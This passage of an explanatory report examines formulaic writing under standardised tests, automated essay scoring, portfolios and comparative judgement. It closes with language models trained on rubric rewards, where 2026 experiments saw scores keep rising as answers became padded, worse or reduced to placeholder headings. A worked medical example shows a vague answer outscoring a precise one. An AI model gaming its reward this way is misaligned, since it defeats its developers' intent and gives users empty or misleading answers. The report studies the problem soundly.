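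According to Perelman, e-rater's measure of organisation started from an ideal essay with an introduction, three main points with supporting ideas, and a conclusion. The program counted how many of these parts were missing. The short essay on chores earlier in this report would have had them all. An essay that developed one excellent reason over several paragraphs would have been missing two main points, and a fourth reason would not have improved the organisation measure. The measure of development was the average length of the parts. Two of the testing service's own researchers found that both measures were so closely tied to the number of words that they could use essay length instead.

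The five-paragraph formula clearly raises at least one component of an e-rater score. But e-rater's designers wanted to reproduce human scores, and a measure based on the five-paragraph essay helped them do it. That may be because human readers like the form, or because essays that use it tend to be longer and more fluent, which readers also reward.

In 2014, Perelman and three students built the BABEL Generator to find out how high a score an essay could get with the right features and no meaning. The program takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay began, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." They submitted the essays to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for admission to postgraduate study, where e-rater scored them. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman,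 2020) reports that 16 of the 38 essays got a 6, the highest score, and none got less than a 4. All but two of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. The experimenters reached that length by shuffling together the paragraphs of two nonsense essays on the same keywords.

On the web page *BABEL Generator*, Perelman mentions another nonsense essay that the software scored 0 as off topic, with a notice that it was too long to score accurately. This hardly changes the result that essays with no content got top marks from a program trained to agree with human readers.

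The testing service responded by building a detector, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They trained a classifier on nonsense essays and essays that people had written in good faith, and it told the two apart every time. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real examinations. It flagged 76, about one in 5,700, all of which human experts had already given a 1 or judged impossible to score. The detector therefore did no harm to honest test-takers. But the low number also suggests that hardly anyone was submitting this kind of nonsense, and Cahill and colleagues agree that a student is unlikely to.

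Perelman calls the gibberish detector a solution in search of a problem. Nobody can take the BABEL Generator into an examination, but a student can memorise a list of impressive words and learn to write at length, and the detector won't flag that. He is right about the detector, but it is less clear how much these tricks would raise an ordinary student's score. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced up to 5 percent of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 percent of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Adding a few long words seems to have little effect, although nonsense made entirely of them scored very well.

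Memorised passages may do more to raise scores. Researchers at the testing service found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. One explanation they offered was that coaching schools there had students memorise large chunks of text. A human reader may mark such text down for being slightly off topic, while the software measures only its grammar and structure. The researchers had not tested this explanation.

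People can notice memorised wording when they see enough of it. Perelman recalls an account from the early 1980s of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of papers that linked their paragraphs with "however", "accordingly" and "therefore", always in that order. A single such paper might have passed as well organised, but the readers saw the formula because they had the whole batch. Florida's officials later spotted template writing in a similar way, across a school's essays.

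### Readers who had no rubric

Mabry claimed that pupils who comply with a rubric get higher scores for emptier writing. Testing this requires reading the essays without the rubric and comparing the results with the official scores, which is roughly what Swain and colleagues did. They used 464 essays that seventh-graders at three middle schools in the south-eastern United States wrote for a state test in 2004. The state kept the prompt secret, but the essays show that pupils had to describe what they enjoyed doing outside school. One reader had given each essay a score from 1 to 4.

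A team of 12 experienced English teachers then read the essays and noted whatever stood out. They identified 32 features: 22 strengths, such as vivid details, metaphors and sensory language, and ten weaknesses, such as faulty spelling and redundant repetition. One pupil, for instance, wrote of going fishing to "let the breezy wind roll right through me". Swain and colleagues used the features to calculate a total for each paper.

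The totals correlated at 0.54 with the state's scores. Fourteen of the 22 strengths went with higher scores, and eight of the ten weaknesses went with lower ones. This counts against the strongest version of Mabry's charge. If the state had been rewarding empty writing, papers with striking details and metaphors should have scored no higher than the rest.

A correlation of 0.54 is only moderate, though, and leaves about 70 percent of the variation in one measure unrelated to the other. Some of that gap must come from the state's crude scoring, since each paper had a single reader and more than nine in ten got a 2 or a 3. Some may come from the team's method, because counting an essay's features differs from judging its quality. Broad or Wilson might object that the team's list of features was just a longer rubric. The schools were also unusual in that both districts had given their teachers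 extensive training in writing, so their pupils may have been drilled in formula less than pupils in the Texas schools Hillocks described.

Average scores can rise without any improvement in writing, even if scores correlate perfectly with independent readers' judgments. Suppose every pupil in a state learns the same trick and gains a point from it. The best writers still score highest and the weakest lowest, so the correlation is unchanged. The state's average rises by a point, but nobody writes any better. To judge whether rising scores mean improvement, we have to look at changes over time.

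### How scores can rise faster than ability

Score inflation occurs when test scores rise more than the ability the test is meant to measure. It can happen without cheating or bad teaching. Daniel Koretz, a Harvard education researcher who has done much of the work on the subject, distinguishes several ways teachers prepare pupils for a test, two of which matter most here.

Reallocation means moving time and effort from the parts of a subject that the test leaves out to the parts it covers. Pupils do get better at what they practise, but people misread the scores as a measure of the whole subject, including the parts that teachers have cut. Smith's teachers were reallocating when they dropped drafting and revision for worksheets as the test approached.

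Coaching means concentrating on details of the test, such as how the questions are worded or what scorers give points for. Pupils who are coached may improve at very little beyond the test. A teacher who has the class memorise an opening paragraph to use with any prompt is coaching. Many lessons fall between coaching and teaching writing. When pupils practise giving three reasons, for example, they are practising both how to support a claim and how to look organised to a scorer.

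Suppose that writing consists of six skills of equal importance: persuading, explaining, telling a story, using sources, revising, and adapting to a particular reader. A class starts with 50 points out of 100 in each. The state tests only persuading and explaining, so the teacher spends more time on those. They rise to 70, while the other four slip to 45. The test score is the average of the two tested skills, so it goes up from 50 to 70, a gain of 20 points. Overall ability is the average of all six:

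(70 + 70 + 45 + 45 + 45 + 45) ÷ 6 = 53.3

The class has improved by 3.3 points, and the other 16.7 points of the gain are inflation.

A few variations show what the result depends on. In each of them, the state reports the same gain of 20 points.

| What happens to the class | Tested skills, in reality | Other four skills | Change in overall ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher finds extra time and cuts nothing | 70 | 50 | +6.7 |
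| The teacher takes some time from other skills | 70 | 45 | +3.3 |
| The teacher takes more time from them | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| The teacher takes some time, and half of the gain comes from coaching | 60 | 45 | 0 |

In the last row, pupils score 70 on the test but would score only 60 on persuasive and explanatory tasks of an unfamiliar kind. Someone who saw only the state's results could not distinguish these four classes. In the first class, nothing has been lost and everyone is better off, but the score still rises three times as much as ability.

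The example also depends on the six skills being equally important. If persuading and explaining each mattered twice as much as each of the other four, the original class would have gained 7.5 points instead of 3.3. Parents who mainly want their children to write clear explanations might welcome the change while others might not, which is the kind of disagreement Messick expected.

### Checking state scores against a national test

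Researchers usually check for score inflation by comparing the results with those of a second test that teachers have not been preparing pupils for. In the United States, the obvious choice is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country and has no consequences for individual pupils. If state scores rise sharply while NAEP scores barely change, inflation is a likely reason.

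NAEP writing scores rose in the years when state tests spread. In 2007, according to Education Week (2008), eighth-graders averaged 156 on a 300-point scale, three points more than in 2002 and six more than in 1998. Twelfth-graders averaged 153, five more than in 2002. The weakest writers improved most. The bottom tenth of twelfth-graders averaged 108, 11 more than in 2002.

These results fit the officials' hope that tests would make schools teach writing to pupils they had neglected. They also count against the idea that writing in general was getting worse under the tests. But a national average combines all states, including those with portfolios and those with no essay test, and much else changed in American schools over those years. The improvement could also have come from formulaic teaching, since even critics such as Wiley accept that a formula can bring quick gains. And NAEP tests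 short, timed writing on a set topic, so a formula that helps on a state test may well help there too.

That last problem affects any comparison between state tests and NAEP. Mo (2014) examined it in *Exploring Task and Genre Demands in the Prompts and Rubrics*, a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University that compared the writing tests of 27 states with NAEP on 90 features of their prompts and rubrics. Mo treated each test as a point in a space with 90 dimensions, one for each feature, and used the straight-line distance between points to measure how much each state's test differed from NAEP.

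Mo then found that eighth-graders from those states did significantly better on NAEP if their state test resembled it than if their state test was very different. Mo concludes that NAEP results reflect both how well pupils write and how well their state's test has prepared them for that kind of assessment.

Pupils in states with tests similar to NAEP may have scored higher on NAEP because they had learned to write better, or because they were familiar with this kind of test. For example, NAEP asks for informative writing, which few state tests included. In a state that tested it, teachers had a reason to teach it, and their pupils may have learned to explain things better. But NAEP also gives pupils two timed tasks and tells them to review their work. Pupils who have taken a similar test know how to divide their time and what the scorers expect, so they could score higher without being better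 writers.

Researchers could tell them apart by giving pupils from both groups of states a task that resembles neither test, such as a piece for a real reader that they revise over a week. If the advantage remained, that would be evidence of learning, and if it disappeared, familiarity would be the better explanation. The advantage could also have a third cause, because states that design tests like NAEP's may differ in other ways, such as the quality of their curriculum. Mo found large differences between states that the model did not explain.

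Mo's analysis of the prompts makes familiarity more plausible. Fourteen percent of the state prompts were ambiguous because they called for two or more kinds of writing at once. Another 9 percent did not make the expected kind clear, for instance because they lacked a verb such as "argue" or "convince". Almost a third of these faulty prompts came with a rubric that judged how well pupils had mastered a particular kind of writing. On those prompts, a pupil could lose points for guessing the wrong kind, and one whose teacher had gone through the state's old prompts would be more likely to guess right and gain points from knowing the test.

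NAEP is an imperfect check on state gains. If a state's test closely resembles NAEP, NAEP scores may share some of the inflation and make the state's gains look more solid than they are. In a state that judges portfolios, pupils might score lower on NAEP than their writing deserves. Mo suggests examining whether the prompts and rubrics reflect good evidence about writing, and does not recommend making the tests more alike.

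The best-known gap between state test results and NAEP results doesn't prove that state scores are inflated. States often report that most of their pupils are proficient, while NAEP finds far fewer. But each state set its own standard for proficiency, so a state could have a high pass rate simply because it had a low pass mark. Inflation also concerns how much scores rise, which a single year's results can't show. In the national writing results published in 2012, only 24 percent of eighth- and twelfth-graders reached the proficient level, and just over half reached the basic level below it. *A Brief History of Accountability and Standardized Testing* reports these figures and treats them as a sign that years of compulsory testing had not worked. But they can't be compared with the 2007 results to see whether pupils had improved or declined, because NAEP had adopted a new framework for its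 writing test in between.

### Taking the formula to college

College is a good test of whether school writing carries over, because the tasks change and nobody scores them with the state's rubric. Sara DeMartino, of the Institute for Learning at the University of Pittsburgh, followed a group of students at an urban high school from the start of ninth grade until they graduated. Their teachers agreed about what academic writing looked like. For all four years, they asked in their rubrics and prompts for an introduction, three pieces of evidence or three body paragraphs, and a conclusion.

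By the end, the students were good at the form and sure that it would serve them well at college. One said that an essay should have five paragraphs and "that is good for school". Brannon and colleagues had predicted this outcome. DeMartino, who was not looking for it, calls it a scaffold that never gets removed.

DeMartino's observations also cover only one school and stop at graduation. For what happens afterwards, DeMartino relies on other writers, who report that the form frustrates college teachers because it keeps students from developing an idea at length. DeMartino adds that students often need remedial teaching. Kerri Smith, in defending the form, said nearly the opposite about first-year students. Both could be right, because Smith was comparing students who knew the form with students who may have had no reliable way of organising an essay, while the frustrated teachers were comparing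 students who knew the form with the writers they wanted. Neither Smith nor those teachers could see how the same students would have written had they been taught differently.

Davis argues more specifically in *Two New Heuristics in Response to Formulaic Writing*, another doctoral dissertation, from Georgia State University, that many high school and college students misuse the five-paragraph theme to find ideas, when it is only a way of arranging them. Nunnally had made much the same point. Students ask which three ideas they can use to support a thesis, when they should ask which ideas support it. A student who asks the first question stops thinking at three ideas, or invents a third as Laurel did. That may do no harm on a 25-minute test about a general topic, but it limits what the essay can say in a course where the student has read several books on the subject and has weeks to write.

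DeMartino advises confining the formula to test writing, where it is useful. Teachers would present test writing as a separate genre, with its own audience and purpose, and spend a few weeks on it before the test. Students would study sample essays and work out what the good ones have in common before seeing the rubric. The rest of the year would be free for other kinds of writing. In the six-skill example, this would limit how much time the tested skills take from the others. DeMartino gives no figures on whether classes taught this way score as well as those that practise for the test all year, which a school worried about its results would want to know first.

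## Does changing the test or the scoring reduce formulaic writing?

States and schools have tried several ways to discourage formulaic writing, each suited to a different explanation of its cause. If scorers are too generous to memorised writing, stricter scoring should help. If Hillocks is right that pupils have nothing to argue from, the test should give them some information to use. A portfolio avoids the timed essay, and judges who only rank essays don't need a detailed rubric.

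### Memorised phrases in Florida

In 2009, Florida's education department flagged 49 schools in 12 districts where fourth-graders had used ready-made phrases in their test essays, up from four schools in 2008. The state called this template writing. Examples in Education Week include "a kaleidoscope of colors encircled me" and "Poof! Now I'm in dragon land". The increase may be partly due to closer checking, because the department had urged scorers to look out for certain phrases.

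Schools probably taught these phrases because Florida's readers gave credit for vivid and precise wording. A phrase like "a kaleidoscope of colours" looks like a child's own invention until the reader sees it again in the next essay from the same school.

Florida's figures also suggest that schools were aiming for a safe score. The share of fourth-graders who earned exactly 4 out of 6 on explanatory prompts rose from 24 percent in 2001 to 39 percent in 2008, while the share who earned a 6 stayed at about 1 percent. The state's education department thought this might reflect teaching that targeted the criteria for a 4. Among eighth-graders, the share who earned a 6 on the same kind of prompt did rise, from 2 to 5 percent. Educators who reviewed the results for the state added that unsuccessful fourth-graders had great difficulty with any structure other than the five-paragraph essay. Defenders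 of the form could reply that these pupils would have had no structure at all without it.

Florida did not punish the pupils. The department decided that memorising phrases was not technically cheating, had the essays graded on their merits, and began discussing consequences for future cases.

### The stricter scoring of 2012

The Florida Department of Education later changed its scoring. According to its *Assessment Archive*, from 2012 scorers paid more attention to correct English and to the quality of details. They expected "relevant, logical, and plausible support" and no longer accepted "contrived statistical claims". Prompts that give pupils no information encourage such claims, because a pupil who needs a third reason can invent a survey in which 85 percent of parents agree.

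Results fell sharply. The 2011 figures below come from *Florida Writing Tests Set Off Alarms; State Board Sets New Cut Score* (Ujifusa, 2012), and the 2012 figures come from an audit for the state, *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment* (Geisinger, Römhild and Chin, 2012).

| Grade | 4.0 or above, 2011 | 4.0 or above, 2012 | 3.5 or above, 2012 | 3.0 or above, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
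| 4 | 81% | 27% | 48% | 81% |
| 8 | 82% | 33% | 52% | 77% |
| 10 | 75% | 38% | 60% | 84% |

The state graded schools partly on how many pupils reached 4.0. On 15 May 2012, the State Board of Education held an emergency meeting and unanimously lowered the mark to 3.0, which brought pass rates back to roughly where they had been. The state had used 3.5 from 2005, according to the Florida Department of Education's *2009 FCAT Writing Fact Sheet*, and it returned to 3.5 in 2013.

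The auditors doubted that pupils were writing any worse, because a whole state's writing was unlikely to collapse in a year and the prompts had produced ordinary results in earlier trials. They thought the stricter criteria had caused the fall, and compared Florida to a railway that starts counting trains as late after two minutes instead of five.

But the state had changed several things at once. It had brought back a second reader for every essay, after two years with only one. If one reader gave a 3 and the other a 4, the essay now got 3.5 and fell short of the passing score, whereas a single reader would have given it a 4 about half the time. In 2012, 21 percent of fourth-graders got 3.5. If half of them had received a 4, the pass rate would have been about 38 percent instead of 27. By this estimate, the second reader accounts for about a fifth of the fall in grades 4 and 8, and about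 30 percent in grade 10. The state also tested more low-performing pupils, according to a local news report, *2012 FCAT Writing Scores Fall Dramatically; State BOE Lowers Standards* (2012).

The rest of the fall comes from tougher scoring of both grammar and details. The published results don't separate the two, so we can't tell how many pupils lost points for invented statistics and how many for bad punctuation.

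Florida kept the same rubric throughout but tightened the standard by choosing new benchmark papers. The Florida Department of Education's *2013 FCAT 2.0 Writing Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rubric had always covered the conventions of English, but that scorers had applied this part leniently. Ujifusa reports that the 2012 commentary on one sample that earned a 2 criticised it for being repetitive, list-like and predictable. An observer at the fourth-grade scorers' training noted that trainers advised scorers to compare essays more with the 18 benchmark papers than with the rubric.

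Even after allowing for the second reader, pass rates in grades 4 and 8 fell by dozens of points under an unchanged rubric. This suggests that the wording of a rubric does not determine what pupils must write, and it supports Hillocks's decision to judge Texas by its sample papers.

The new scoring discouraged stock phrases but still left room for memorised stories. Trainers told scorers not to let one or two beautiful sentences raise an essay's score much, and to treat dialogue as "fluff" unless it moved the story along. Both rules would hurt a pupil who relied on stock phrases. But the fourth-grade prompt asked for a story about a camel ride, and the trainers said that pupils only had to mention the camel or the ride. A child who had memorised an adventure in dragon land could therefore still have used it by adding a mention of a camel.

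Teachers also had little time to adjust. The state sent districts a memo on 5 July 2011 (Sunshine State News, *Anatomy of FCAT Failure*, 2012) and new sample essays on 31 August (Florida Department of Education, *Writing Calibration Scoring Guides*). Scoring began the following March. The state's education commissioner, Gerard Robinson, later said that teachers and districts should have had more information.

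By 2013, the department had also said in its list of questions and answers that rote memorisation, implausible statistics, pretentious language and overused rhetorical questions were not appropriate. It gave pupils 60 minutes instead of 45, then announced "significant gains". Matthew Di Carlo points out in *The FCAT Writing, On the Wall* (National Education Policy Center, 2013) that the share of pupils scoring 3.5 or above rose from 54 to 58 percent, but the share scoring 3.0 or above rose only from 81 to 82 percent. Even the larger rise could have come from the extra 15 minutes.

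These figures don't show whether pupils stopped memorising. To find out, someone would have to count stock phrases in essays from the same schools before and after the change. Even that count might miss a switch to less conspicuous formulas, since the department's list also showed teachers which devices to drop.

### Giving pupils something to argue from

Pupils who are told not to invent statistics still need a source of real ones, so Hillocks preferred tests like New York's, which supplied texts to write about. Only 5 percent of teachers there described teaching a formula. But New York's repetitive benchmark papers showed that pupils given texts don't necessarily write an argument.

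Hillocks also advised a programme at Maine West High School, in a Chicago suburb. Illinois was the state where he had found the most formulaic writing. The teachers Seth McLowry and Sherri Koeppen led the programme. Ninth-grade English classes spent five or six weeks on Toulmin's scheme of claims, evidence and warrants, while biology and social studies teachers learned to use it in their own assignments.

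Pupils took one test at the start of the school year and a parallel one at the end. One was about a high school and the other about a shopping mall. In both, the institution wanted to change its security policy in ways that would affect teenagers' rights. Pupils received the policy and the proposed changes, tables of thefts and other incidents over five years, figures on the growth in pupils or shoppers, and a page of comments from people involved. They had one lesson to read and start planning, and wrote the next day.

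Hillocks wrote the scoring guide, which credited evidence, warrants, qualifications and rebuttals. Raters working blind scored a random sample of about half the pupils in each class. The average gain was over 1.2 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a typical pupil at the end of the year would have outscored almost nine in ten pupils at the start.

Hillocks reproduces one letter from the end of the year, which he considers typical of the top fifth. Its writer argues for more cameras and guards at the school, noting that vandalism cases had risen from 17 to 48 and battery cases from 40 to 107, while the number of pupils had grown much more slowly. The writer also quotes a teacher of 26 years' experience who says that conditions have never been worse. Recognizing that the rise in crime has to be compared with the school's growth is far better reasoning than anything in the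 Texas samples.

The letter still has a large gap, because nothing in it shows that cameras or guards reduce crime. The pupil proposes "more of what is already in place", although crime had risen with those measures in place. The pupil also concedes that the plan would cost money, then asks whether money matters more than children's security. Kohn or Wilson might suspect that the pupil included this concession and reply because the scoring guide rewarded a rebuttal. One letter isn't enough to tell, but checking how many of the others had a similar paragraph could help.

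The programme changed teaching and scoring together. Hillocks reports no comparison group, and ninth-graders would probably have improved somewhat in a year anyway. The scoring guide also rewarded exactly what the lessons had taught, so a general reader might have seen a smaller improvement. But pupils had the supplied information in both tests, so it can't explain the gain.

Another result suggests that giving students information does little until they are taught to use it. Hillocks and his students gave the shopping mall test to tenth-graders at a Chicago public school before teaching them to argue. Most avoided the evidence provided and relied on their own feelings and opinions. By the second test, most had learned to use the evidence. Hillocks partly blames Illinois schools for teaching pupils that opinions were enough. If so, a state that added data to its prompts would see much the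 same essays until teachers changed their lessons. The new prompts might give teachers a reason to make that change, which is how Hillocks interprets what happened in New York.

### Portfolios

A portfolio removes the secret prompt and the time limit, and it lets pupils look things up. *Putting Portfolios to the Test* (Schulz, 1993) describes a Vermont fourth-grader, called Henry in the article, who had nightmares after hearing a Holocaust survivor speak. Henry wrote an 18-page draft of everything he could remember, then worked it into three typed pages. He could not have done that in 45 minutes on a topic set by the state.

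Vermont piloted its portfolios in 1990. Fourth-graders collected a story, poem, play or personal narrative; a response to something such as a book or a current event; and another piece of prose. They chose their best piece with their teacher. Readers scored the work from 1 to 4 for purpose, organisation, detail, voice and usage.

The teachers who designed the writing portfolio had assumed nobody would score it, and argued that scoring would ruin it as a way of learning. Richard Mills, the state's education commissioner, insisted on scoring it because he wanted to compare schools. Geof Hewitt, who led the planning committee, hoped one day to read a headline about Bennington's schools ranking highest in voice.

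Readers often disagreed about how to score Vermont's writing portfolios. The research organisation RAND evaluated the programme from the start and reported on its first statewide year in *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1993). Stecher's *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform* later reviewed this work alongside results from other states. In 1993, when two readers scored one part of a portfolio on one criterion, their scores correlated at only 0.45, which means one reader's scores predicted about a fifth of the variation in the other's. Adding up all the parts and criteria raised the correlation to 0.63, so Vermont published only total scores.

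Training helped less in writing than in mathematics. By 1995, the correlation between readers' total scores for mathematics portfolios was 0.80 in grade 4 and 0.89 in grade 8, but for writing portfolios it was only 0.64 and 0.66. The correlations for Kentucky's writing portfolios were slightly higher, at 0.67 and 0.70.

Stecher traces the problem to the freedom that made portfolios attractive. When every portfolio contains different work, the rubric has to be general enough to cover all of it, and readers can interpret general descriptions differently. A pupil may also write a good poem and a poor letter, and a portfolio contains too few pieces for such differences to even out. The state could have made scores more consistent by having everyone write on the same topic in the same form, but that would have largely recreated the essay test.

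Pupils also worked under different conditions. A quarter of Vermont's teachers said that pupils did not revise their pieces, while a tenth said the average piece went through three revisions. Michele Cross, Henry's teacher, worried that some teachers would correct the work heavily to make their schools look good. She asked whether a portfolio would then measure the pupil's skill or the teacher's interference.

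The National Assessment of Educational Progress also tried writing portfolios. Pupils' portfolio scores correlated at only 0.15 with their scores on its timed essay, which Stecher takes as a reason to doubt the portfolio scores. Readers disagreed no more than in Vermont, so their disagreement can't fully explain the low correlation. The portfolios may have reflected the help pupils received, but they may also have captured abilities that a short timed essay misses, so the low correlation could also be used as evidence against timed essays.

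Vermont turned to more conventional tests to compare its schools, and by 2000 portfolios had a smaller role. The expense probably contributed, since scoring cost at least $13 per portfolio, more than twice the price of scoring and reporting most multiple-choice tests. Kentucky kept its writing portfolios when it redesigned its tests in 1998, but dropped the mathematics ones.

Portfolios were better at changing lessons. Kentucky's teachers reported spending more time on writing for different purposes and less on spelling, punctuation and grammar. They also gave pupils more choice of ideas to write about, and only 6 percent of those Hillocks interviewed described teaching a formula. Cross, whose school had taught drafting and revision for years, named just one effect of the portfolio on her writing lessons. Because the state scored voice, she had pupils write more poetry and persuasive letters,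 so teaching to the rubric widened the range of their writing.

The stakes still distorted teaching in Kentucky. The state came to test writing, reading and science in grade 4, and mathematics and social studies in grade 5. Many teachers in each grade then spent more time on the subjects tested in that grade, though the children's ages gave no good reason to divide the subjects this way. A test that requires varied writing can make writing lessons more varied, but it doesn't stop teachers from favouring the subjects the state tests in their grade.

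### Comparing essays in pairs

England has combined teacher-assessed portfolios with a checklist. Tes, a British education magazine, reported that the exams regulator, Ofqual, found 15 large-scale assessments of writing at the end of primary school, mostly in English-speaking countries, and that only England and the Caribbean used a portfolio marked by teachers. Another Tes article reported that, to do well in England, pupils had to show they had mastered every item on a list of requirements, including points of grammar and punctuation. Teachers therefore had a reason to make sure that each item appeared in a pupil's work, whether or not the writing needed it. Schools also complained that other schools were applying different standards, according to No More Marking's *8 years of maintaining standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales*.

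No More Marking is a company that sells an alternative called comparative judgement. Chris Wheadon, who used to work for an English exam board, founded it, but the idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *Compare the marking* explains. A judge reads two pieces of writing and decides which is better, without scoring either against a list of criteria. Many judges do this with many pairs, so that each piece meets several others. Software then works out the set of quality values that best fits all the decisions. In the usual model, if two essays have values *a* and *b*, the chance that a judge prefers the first is

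e^(a − b) ÷ (1 + e^(a − b))

When two essays are equally good, each wins half the time. An essay that is one unit better than its opponent wins 73 percent of the time, and an essay that is two units better wins 88 percent. An essay that beats strong opponents therefore scores higher than one that wins equally often against weak ones.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Assessing extended writing* defends the method by comparing it to judging colours. Most people can easily say which of two shades of blue is darker, but they would struggle to rate the darkness of one shade from 1 to 10. In traditional marking, teachers have to do the harder task.

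Comparative judgement has shown good consistency in early studies. In a study of 349 Year 6 pupils (aged 10 and 11), a teacher and a senior moderator had a 70 percent chance of giving a piece the same grade under England's official rubric. With comparative judgement the figure was 88 percent, Tes reports. One of the researchers, Daisy Christodoulou, is a prominent advocate of the method, so an independent repeat would be useful. Wheadon, Barmby and colleagues (2020), in *A comparative judgement approach to the large-scale assessment of primary writing*, also conclude that the method seems to overcome the reliability problems of rubrics. Across more than 55,000 pieces by primary pupils, average reliability was between 0.85 and 0.91, where 1 would mean a perfectly dependable ranking. These reliability figures aren't directly comparable with Vermont's correlations, which compare one reader with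 another, because each piece's position in the ranking combines several judgements.

Australian schools have tried comparative judgement for similar reasons. Teacher magazine's *Using comparative judgement* describes a trial with 25 schools. The trial's organisers had found that teachers could not reliably place pupils on a written scale of progress.

Comparative judgement answers one objection to rubrics well. The teacher in Wilson's account, who had to give a 4 to a paper she found vacuous, could have voted for the other paper. It does less to address Broad's concern that readers should discuss their disagreements, since the software combines their judgements into a single ranking. It also takes away what Andrade valued in rubrics, because a pupil who learns that a story came 140th out of 200 still doesn't know what the grades are based on.

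It is much less clear whether comparing essays reduces formulaic writing. Research on the method has concentrated on how well judges agree, and judges could agree perfectly because they all prefer neat five-paragraph essays. An unusual essay has a better chance than it would under a checklist, since a judge can prefer it for any reason. But a judge comparing essays quickly may notice length and tidy organisation first. Teachers can also look for patterns in the winning essays, much like the teachers Swain and colleagues described, who searched returned essays for a hidden rubric.

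Researchers could test this with writing from No More Marking, which began with five schools and 256 pupils in 2016 and has since assessed over two million pieces. They could check whether essays from schools that have used the system for years have become more alike in structure or wording than essays from schools that have just joined. That comparison would be more informative than another study of agreement.

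Generative AI has given schools and exam bodies new reasons to reconsider how they assess writing. *English writing assessment research*, from Scotland's national exam body, the SQA, describes surveys of more than 1,000 learners and 400 educators. The accompanying review, which covers research up to 2026, sorts current methods into four groups: comparative judgement, criterion-based frameworks, methods based on content and authorial voice, and scenario-based assessment. Its inclusion makes comparative judgement a serious option for Scotland, but a review of methods can't show how teachers would respond to a new one.

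The method is also changing. In *Innovative Assessment for Schools*, No More Marking now recommends that AI make 90 percent of the judgements and people 10 percent. Each of the company's national assessments last year drew over 1,100 schools and 45,000 pieces of writing, so this saves teachers considerable time. But a large group of teachers has varied tastes, and a trick that impresses one may annoy another. If an AI judge favours a certain kind of opening or a certain length, it will probably do so in every school, and a formula that exploits this would work everywhere. The human judgements could expose the problem if someone checks the essays on which people and the AI disagree.

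## Do language models trained on rubric rewards write to a template?

When an AI judge favours a certain kind of essay, pupils write to a formula only once they or their teachers discover the preference. Training can fit a language model to that preference much sooner, because the model gets a score for every answer it writes and may write a million of them. In several experiments from 2026, models trained on rubric scores improved at first. Later their answers grew longer, and often worse, while the scores kept rising. In one experiment the answers became largely repeated headings and placeholder lists.

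### From rubric to reward

Reinforcement learning makes the model being trained, called the policy, more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. It works best in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. No program can check whether medical advice is sound, so developers use a second model, the training judge, to score each answer against a rubric.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish fixed principles that apply to every prompt, such as honesty, from rubrics written for a single prompt. Most of the experiments below use the second kind, so each question comes with its own list of criteria. A training step with a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), goes like this:

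1. The policy writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. The training judge reads each answer and decides, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion.
3. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight. The result is the rubric reward.
4. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for its group.
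5. It adjusts the policy to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

If the criteria have weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, and each verdict *s* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

reward = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) ÷ (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly and in which direction an answer changes the policy. Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer that avoids a fault earns that fault's weight. Verdicts don't have to be yes or no. *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models for open-ended writing, has the judge give each item a whole-number mark, then divides the total by the maximum possible.

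The policy is trained on scores without access to the rubric, whereas Andrade's pupils could check a draft against their criteria. The rubric also changes with each question, so the policy can only carry over habits that raise scores under many rubrics, and a way of writing that scores well on any question is already close to a formula.

### A padded answer and a short one

Suppose a patient asks about taking a painkiller with another medicine, and answers are scored on a rubric with five criteria. One answer is long and tidy but says only that "some medicines can interact" and that the patient should take "the recommended amount". Another gives the interaction and the dose in two plain sentences.

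| Criterion | Weight | Padded answer, lenient judge | Padded answer, strict judge | Short answer, either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is organised | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is clear | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advises seeing a clinician | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names the drug interaction | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives the dose | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.4** | **0.7** |

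Suppose the policy writes two answers of each kind. With the lenient judge, the average score is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so each padded answer has an advantage of +1, each short one has −1, and training pushes the policy towards padding. With the strict judge, the average is 0.55 and the signs are reversed. The size of the lead hardly matters, because each score's distance from the average is divided by the standard deviation. The advantages would be the same if the padded answers had won by only 0.01.

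The policy can gain reward from the judge's mistakes or from gaps in the rubric, and a better judge helps only with the mistakes. For example, a third answer might meet all five criteria, then add a page on the history of painkillers and a false statement about how to store them. The strict judge would have to give it 1.0, well above the short answer, because no criterion covers irrelevant or false material.

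### The case for rubric rewards

The main alternatives to rubric rewards are to have a judge give the whole answer a single score or to train a reward model on people's preferences between answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference-based models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. They argue that a rubric at least makes explicit what the score is for.

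A language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, working from a reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, which yields 780 units, and 5 for recommending only about 150 units at first. Explaining why a full correction would be risky earns another 4. A vague answer should score badly on this rubric, which requires far more substance than anything in the Texas scoring guide.

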